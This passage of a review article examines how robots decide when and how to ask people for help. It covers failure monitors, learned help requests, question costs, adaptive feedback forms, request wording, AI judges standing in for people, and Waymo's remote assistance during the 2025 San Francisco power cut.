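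For one policy, about 14 attempts in 100 failed, all by running out of time. Spotting a failure immediately would save the time spent on that attempt, equivalent to 0.23 resets, so spotting all 14 would save about 3.2 resets. Each false alarm would waste the equivalent of about 1.2 resets, counting the repeated attempt, so three false alarms among the 86 successful attempts would waste more than the detector saved. Across the two main policies, a detector that caught every failure immediately would lose its benefit if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0–3.3% of successful attempts.

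Real monitors did worse. One tuned for 5% false alarms produced about 7% on new attempts. When the robot could only carry on as before, every monitor raised the alarm too late in more than half of the failures that had once been recoverable. For these two policies, no monitor was shown to be better than never intervening. One monitor did help a weaker policy that failed 34% of the time.

These figures depend on how much harm a failure does. The simulated robots lost only time, but many more false alarms are acceptable when an arm may spill coffee on a laptop. The figures also depend on how the robot responds to an alarm. Replacing the reset with a short recovery movement cut the net time lost by using the monitors by a factor of at least three. Asking a person may reduce that loss further, but RESCUE did not test this.

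Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, train a robot to predict whether asking for help will be worthwhile. The robot explores tunnels and other difficult terrain, and a remote operator can give it a point to head for. A neural network is trained to estimate how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after the operator intervenes, based on the robot's recent movement, the local map and the history of earlier requests.

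The training data came from 134 simulated missions. The robot earned reward for exploring new ground and for requests that led to progress. When nobody responded to a request, the robot lost reward if it then made progress anyway and gained some if it stayed stuck. After training, it mostly asked for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone, and especially when help was likely to work.

Twenty people then supervised a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot outdoors while also checking the objects it detected. The fixed rule in the table asked for help when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had found no new ground for 10 seconds.

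| Measure | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Requests per mission | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests that led to an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |

All three advantages over the fixed rule were statistically significant, and operators also reported a lower workload. A robot that made progress after asking for help might have freed itself anyway, so the team replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help. Help added 7.7 m² of explored ground on average.

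The policy accounts for the operator only through the recent history of requests and what followed them. It does not build a profile of each person or keep learning during a mission. Because it relies on a measure of progress that the robot can compute, it can detect when the robot is stuck, but not when the robot is doing something the user dislikes. The participants were also mostly novices.

### Misses, needless requests and unfamiliar scenes

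No common test covers all these methods, so their error rates aren't directly comparable. The methods differ most clearly in which type of error the designer can limit.

| Method | What the designer can limit | What can still grow | In unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | Tasks where the right option is left out | Needless questions | The guarantee no longer holds |
| ThriftyDAgger | Requests, approximately | Failures | Novelty triggers a request |
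| INSIGHT | Neither error | Both | Misses rise sharply |
| R2-VLA | Failed tasks | Requests | Needs new calibration |
| Learned requests | Neither error | Both | Worked outdoors after training in simulation |

Some newer VLA monitors use conformal prediction to limit false alarms instead. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) and *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) use successful attempts to set their thresholds, so that at most a chosen share of future successes triggers an alarm. This doesn't limit how many failures the monitors miss, and it also requires new attempts to resemble the old ones. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a monitor to a 5% false alarm rate, but it raised alarms on 26.5% of successful attempts at tasks it had not been tuned on.

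More varied training can improve detection. Karli and colleagues tested INSIGHT on simulated tasks that were very different from the real ones it had trained on. It flagged 39% of the failed attempts when trained only on familiar scenes, and 72% when its training also included altered scenes.

Even when a robot is right to raise an alarm, it may not be able to tell people what has gone wrong, especially on an unfamiliar task. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trained a classifier to name the type of failure. On a real robot, one version identified the type correctly 54% of the time on tasks it had seen before and 22% on new ones, where guessing would score 20%.

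## What people still have to supply

A robot that learns its reward from people no longer needs an engineer to write down the weights. Someone still has to decide what the weights apply to, which behaviours people can choose between, how the robot should interpret their answers, when it may interrupt them and whom it should ask. A robot can now learn part of each decision:

| Choice | What a robot can learn | What people still supply |
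|---|---|---|
| Candidate features | New features, from corrections or demonstrations | Someone who notices that one is missing |
| Trajectories on offer | Which pair to show, and in which scene | A simulator or planner, and the range of scenes |
| Model of the person | How reliable each kind of feedback is | The formula, and a known reward to calibrate it |
| Threshold for asking | The score at which to ask | An acceptable failure rate or a price per question |
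| Whose answers count | How much people disagree | A rule for settling the disagreement |

Language models can propose features, but FLEX looks for a missing feature only after a user types a correction. CRED designs its own scenes, but only ones its simulator can represent. Ghosal and colleagues' robot fitted β for each kind of feedback but kept the exponential formula. Calibration can find the threshold that keeps failures below 20%, but people still have to decide whether 20% is acceptable, which depends on whether a failure means late coffee or a ruined laptop.

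Some of these choices are easier to get right than reward weights. People soon notice when a robot asks too often, and the same penalty per question can work for many tasks. But a missing feature is still just as hard to notice, because its absence has no effect until the robot encounters something the feature concerns, such as a laptop.

Data alone can't settle whose answers should count. Suppose a visitor orders the coffee and the laptop belongs to someone else. The visitor cares only about length, with a weight of −1, and the owner only about the laptop, with a weight of −2. If the robot adds up their scores, the straight path gets −2 and the detour −1, so it takes the detour. If the owner's weight is −0.5, the totals are −0.5 and −1, so the robot takes the straight path.

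The robot can learn only β times the reward from an owner's choices, so it can't distinguish an owner with a weight of −2 and β = 1 from one with a weight of −0.5 and β = 4. Both prefer the detour, but the robot can't tell from their answers how much the laptop matters compared with the visitor's time. Someone has to choose a common scale, or decide that owners can veto risks to their property.

### What questions cost people

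The question people think a robot should ask may not be the easiest one to answer. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) had 18 people teach three kitchen skills to Simon, a humanoid robot. Simon asked whether a motion was correct, requested another demonstration from a particular starting point, or asked about one feature of the task. Participants then ranked the three kinds of question.

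| Simon's question | Time to ask | Time to answer | Ranked easiest | Ranked smartest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 10 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 3 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| "Should I keep this orientation at the start?" | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 5 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

The ranking for smartness was statistically significant (p = 0.001), but the ranking for ease was not (p = 0.21). Each kind of question was paired with a different skill, so the skill may explain part of the difference.

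A question can take much longer than the answer to it. The robot Simon had to perform a whole motion before asking whether it was correct, so that question took about 17 seconds in all, the same as a question about a feature. A request for a demonstration took 31 seconds. Excluding people who misunderstood the feature questions, the average answer to one took only 4.1 seconds.

A quick answer can also leave out something important. Most people gave Simon a plain yes or no, and some later said they hadn't trusted it to understand more. One person answered "yes" about a way of pouring cereal that would work only with a full box. A robot that records this answer without the condition will spill cereal or pour none once the box is half empty.

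In a separate experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz had people take the learner's role. Twelve people learned four tasks from videos and could ask the experimenter anything about how to do them. They asked roughly 41 questions each. Of these, 82% concerned a feature of the task, such as whether an object's colour mattered, and only 4% were requests for a demonstration. People often showed what they meant by holding up an object or acting out a movement. The robot Simon did the same, so it could ask about the angle of its hand without naming the angle.

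Cakmak and Thomaz found that teachers sometimes ignore a robot's questions, especially ones they consider bad. Even so, in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak et al., 2010), people found a robot more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach when it asked questions than when it learned passively. But *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* cites evidence that people dislike constant questions, and a proposal to let the teacher decide when the robot may ask.

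The wording of a robot's question also affects how much effort it takes to answer. Participants in Merker and colleagues' study reported less workload when the robot named the feature it was unsure about. There is less evidence on fatigue because experiments are short. A person who willingly answers 15 questions in a laboratory may not want to answer 15 every day from a household robot.

### Choosing the form of the answer

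A robot can reduce people's effort by asking for detailed feedback only where it needs it. *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), from Oregon State University, describes a robot that chooses which situation to ask about and what form the answer should take. The person may approve or reject an action, pick the safer of two, correct the robot or demonstrate a safe action.

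The method has four steps:

1. The robot sorts situations into groups with similar features, such as whether a fragile object is in the way.
2. It draws more questions from groups where people's answers have contradicted its predictions.
3. It picks a form of feedback by weighing how much that form has been teaching it against the effort involved and the chance of getting a reply. Forms it has rarely received get a bonus.
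4. It updates its predictions and repeats the process until it reaches a limit on questions or its predictions match the answers closely enough.

Thirty people tested this with a Kinova arm that delivered a soft toy and a rigid box across a tabletop with obstacles. They first practised each form of feedback and rated how much effort it took and how likely they would be to respond. Each person then taught the arm in four ways. The penalty in the table measures the harm from collisions after training, so lower is better.

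| Method | Average penalty | Workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the situation and the form | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Ghosal and colleagues' method | 5.00 | 2.64 |
| Chooses the situation, always asks for demonstrations | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Chooses the form, random situations | 11.55 | 2.26 |

Both choices seem to matter, since fixing the form or picking situations at random more than doubled the penalty. But the new method's 1.17-point lead over Ghosal and colleagues' method could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of the new method's average is 1.21.

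The full method did not significantly reduce workload compared with any of the others. Among the forms of feedback, the only significant difference in workload was between approval (2.11 on a seven-point scale) and demonstration (2.62). That is a modest reduction, and an approval carries much less information than a demonstration.

The designers also had to decide how the robot should interpret each answer. When a person rejects an action without saying how bad it is, the robot records it as severe. When a person corrects an action, the robot treats every other action in that situation as unacceptable. At the coffee table, a user who pushes the cup around the left side of the laptop would teach this robot that the right side is forbidden, even if the user would accept either side.

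The robot learns which actions cause no harm, mild harm or severe harm, but the team also set the penalties for these categories by hand, at 0, 5 and 10 in its experiments. So people's answers can't show that breaking a vase is 20 times as bad as denting a box. The method also assumes that answers are immediate and accurate, and it has worked only in settings divided into separate positions, such as the squares of a grid.

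### Wording a request for help

When a robot needs physical help, the person has to understand the request well enough to act on it. Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery*, gave the same requests to people with different information. In four browser games, 62 people took the robot's part and wrote requests, for example to connect two of its components. Other people then tried to carry them out. "Experts" saw reference information, such as the names of the parts, while "novices" did not. (These terms describe what was on the screen, not anyone's background.)

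For the 321 requests that both groups received, experts succeeded 76.9% of the time and novices 60.1%. Novices also reported a higher workload (47.4 compared with 37.7). The gap remained even though the writers knew what information the reader might lack.

The gap was largest in the repair game, where the parts had made-up names such as "Vornak":

| Request | Experts succeeded | Novices succeeded |
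|---|---|---|
| Names the parts | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and describes the parts | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Only describes the parts | 85.7% | 68.8% |

The writers chose their own wording, so requests with descriptions may also have been better in other ways. The explanation is still plausible, because a novice couldn't find out which part was the Vornak. In a game about fetching an object, novices could explore the building and read the room names, and the gap was not significant. A robot should therefore prioritize information that the helper can't discover while helping.

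Language models had the same difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 24 requests in total. Experts succeeded with these requests 73.9% of the time, and novices 57.5%. Both groups received the same requests, so the test doesn't show how well the models could write for a particular reader.

Choosing a request that suits novices can make things harder for experts. Ekpo and colleagues compared two rules for picking from the human-written requests. When the choice was based on how much task information a request contained, 87.5% of experts and 25.0% of novices succeeded. When it was based on whether an average listener was predicted to succeed, 62.5% of each group did. These figures are rough because the comparison used only eight scenes, but they show why a smaller gap between the groups isn't always an improvement. A robot that adapted its wording to each person would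 avoid this tradeoff, but it would first have to learn what that person knows.

The games allowed no follow-up questions. In a home, a person could ask the robot what a Vornak is, which would help if the robot could answer in time.

### AI judges in place of people

A robot could avoid interrupting people by putting its questions to another AI model. RL-VLM-F, which Yufei Wang and colleagues published in 2024, did this for comparisons. It showed a vision-language model two images from a simulated robot's attempts, along with a written goal, and asked which image was closer to the goal. It then trained a reward function on the answers, as it would have with a person's. The models it used, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro, are long out of date, but the basic method is still used.

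In more recent measurements, the reward models that Tian and colleagues describe agreed with people much less often about tool use than about picking and placing objects. None of the evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested warned when the necessary camera view was missing, though a person probably would have.

These tests measure whether a model recognises which attempt people in general would call better, but an individual may want something else. If 70% of users prefer the detour and 30% the straight path, a judge that always answers "detour" agrees with the majority but is wrong every time for the rest. A better camera or a larger model would not change that unless the judge learned something about the individual user.

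Asking the same judge repeatedly can hide this problem. Suppose the coffee robot asks an AI judge "straight or detour?" six times, gets "detour" each time and treats the answers as though they came from its user. At β = 1, its belief that the user is careful rises from 0.50 to 0.998, even though the six answers repeat one general opinion and contain nothing specific to this user.

AI judges are therefore best suited to questions that have the same answer for everyone, such as whether the cup reached the table. They are less useful for personal preferences, which the planners in the ADAPT tests often failed to guess. People also have to decide which questions are matters of personal preference, because a model may treat a personal habit as a mistake.

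### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Commercial driverless taxis already ask people for help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which provided more than 400,000 rides a week. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars, although some cars will have been parked and some assistants deal with collisions and emergency services. Waymo keeps its actual ratio of operators to vehicles confidential. These numbers have probably changed, because The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that the company was deploying cars in 15 US cities.

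Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars request help. US Senator Edward Markey's office asked seven companies, and all seven refused to answer, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Staff numbers don't reveal the rate either, because Waymo's assistants would have time for a request on every ride. Waymo's figures work out at about 34 rides for every hour an assistant is on duty, which would leave more than a minute and a half per request, and Waymo says that most exchanges last only seconds.

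The companies' replies to Markey describe how much control the remote workers have:

| Company | What a remote worker can do |
|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice |
| May Mobility | Suggest a driving choice, or approve one the vehicle proposes |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path; in rare cases, prompt a stopped car to leave a fast road at 2 mph |
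| Tesla | Give advice or change the path; as a last resort, drive the car at up to 10 mph |

Waymo had used its 2 mph tool only in training. In normal operation, all five companies leave the driving to the vehicle, which can reject advice it judges unsafe. One reason is delay. A one-way signal between a Waymo car and an assistant takes about 150 milliseconds if the assistant is in the United States and 250 if the assistant is abroad. At 30 mph, a car covers two to three and a half metres in that time, and the assistant then needs a few seconds to look and reply. That is soon enough to help the car decide how to pass a parked lorry, but too late to prevent a collision.

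The vehicle also needs something safe to do if no answer comes. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the example of a truck that pulls off the freeway. Waymo said in its letter to Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers.

A car that can reject advice may still act on a wrong answer. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can use its own sensors to check a suggested path for obstacles, but it is harder for it to check a fact that it asked about because it was unsure.

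Companies try to reduce wrong answers by training the people who respond to their robots' requests. Waymo's assistants must pass a test for each type of request they handle and retrain every six months. They can log out when tired, and the system passes their work to someone else. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, and the company trains them to manage fatigue. A household robot has no trained staff to ask, so it must rely on whoever is at home.

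A small staff can serve a large fleet only if the cars don't all need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that requests rose far above the usual level at about 5 pm. Replies slowed, and some cars waiting at intersections added to the congestion. The company suspended its service 55 minutes later.

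Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and staff or emergency workers had to move it after the others. Each request may have been a sensible precaution for a single car, but the cars were uncertain for the same reason, so hundreds of them could need the same answer at once.

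Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests. It can also mark a whole area as without power, so cars there have less need to ask about each dark signal.
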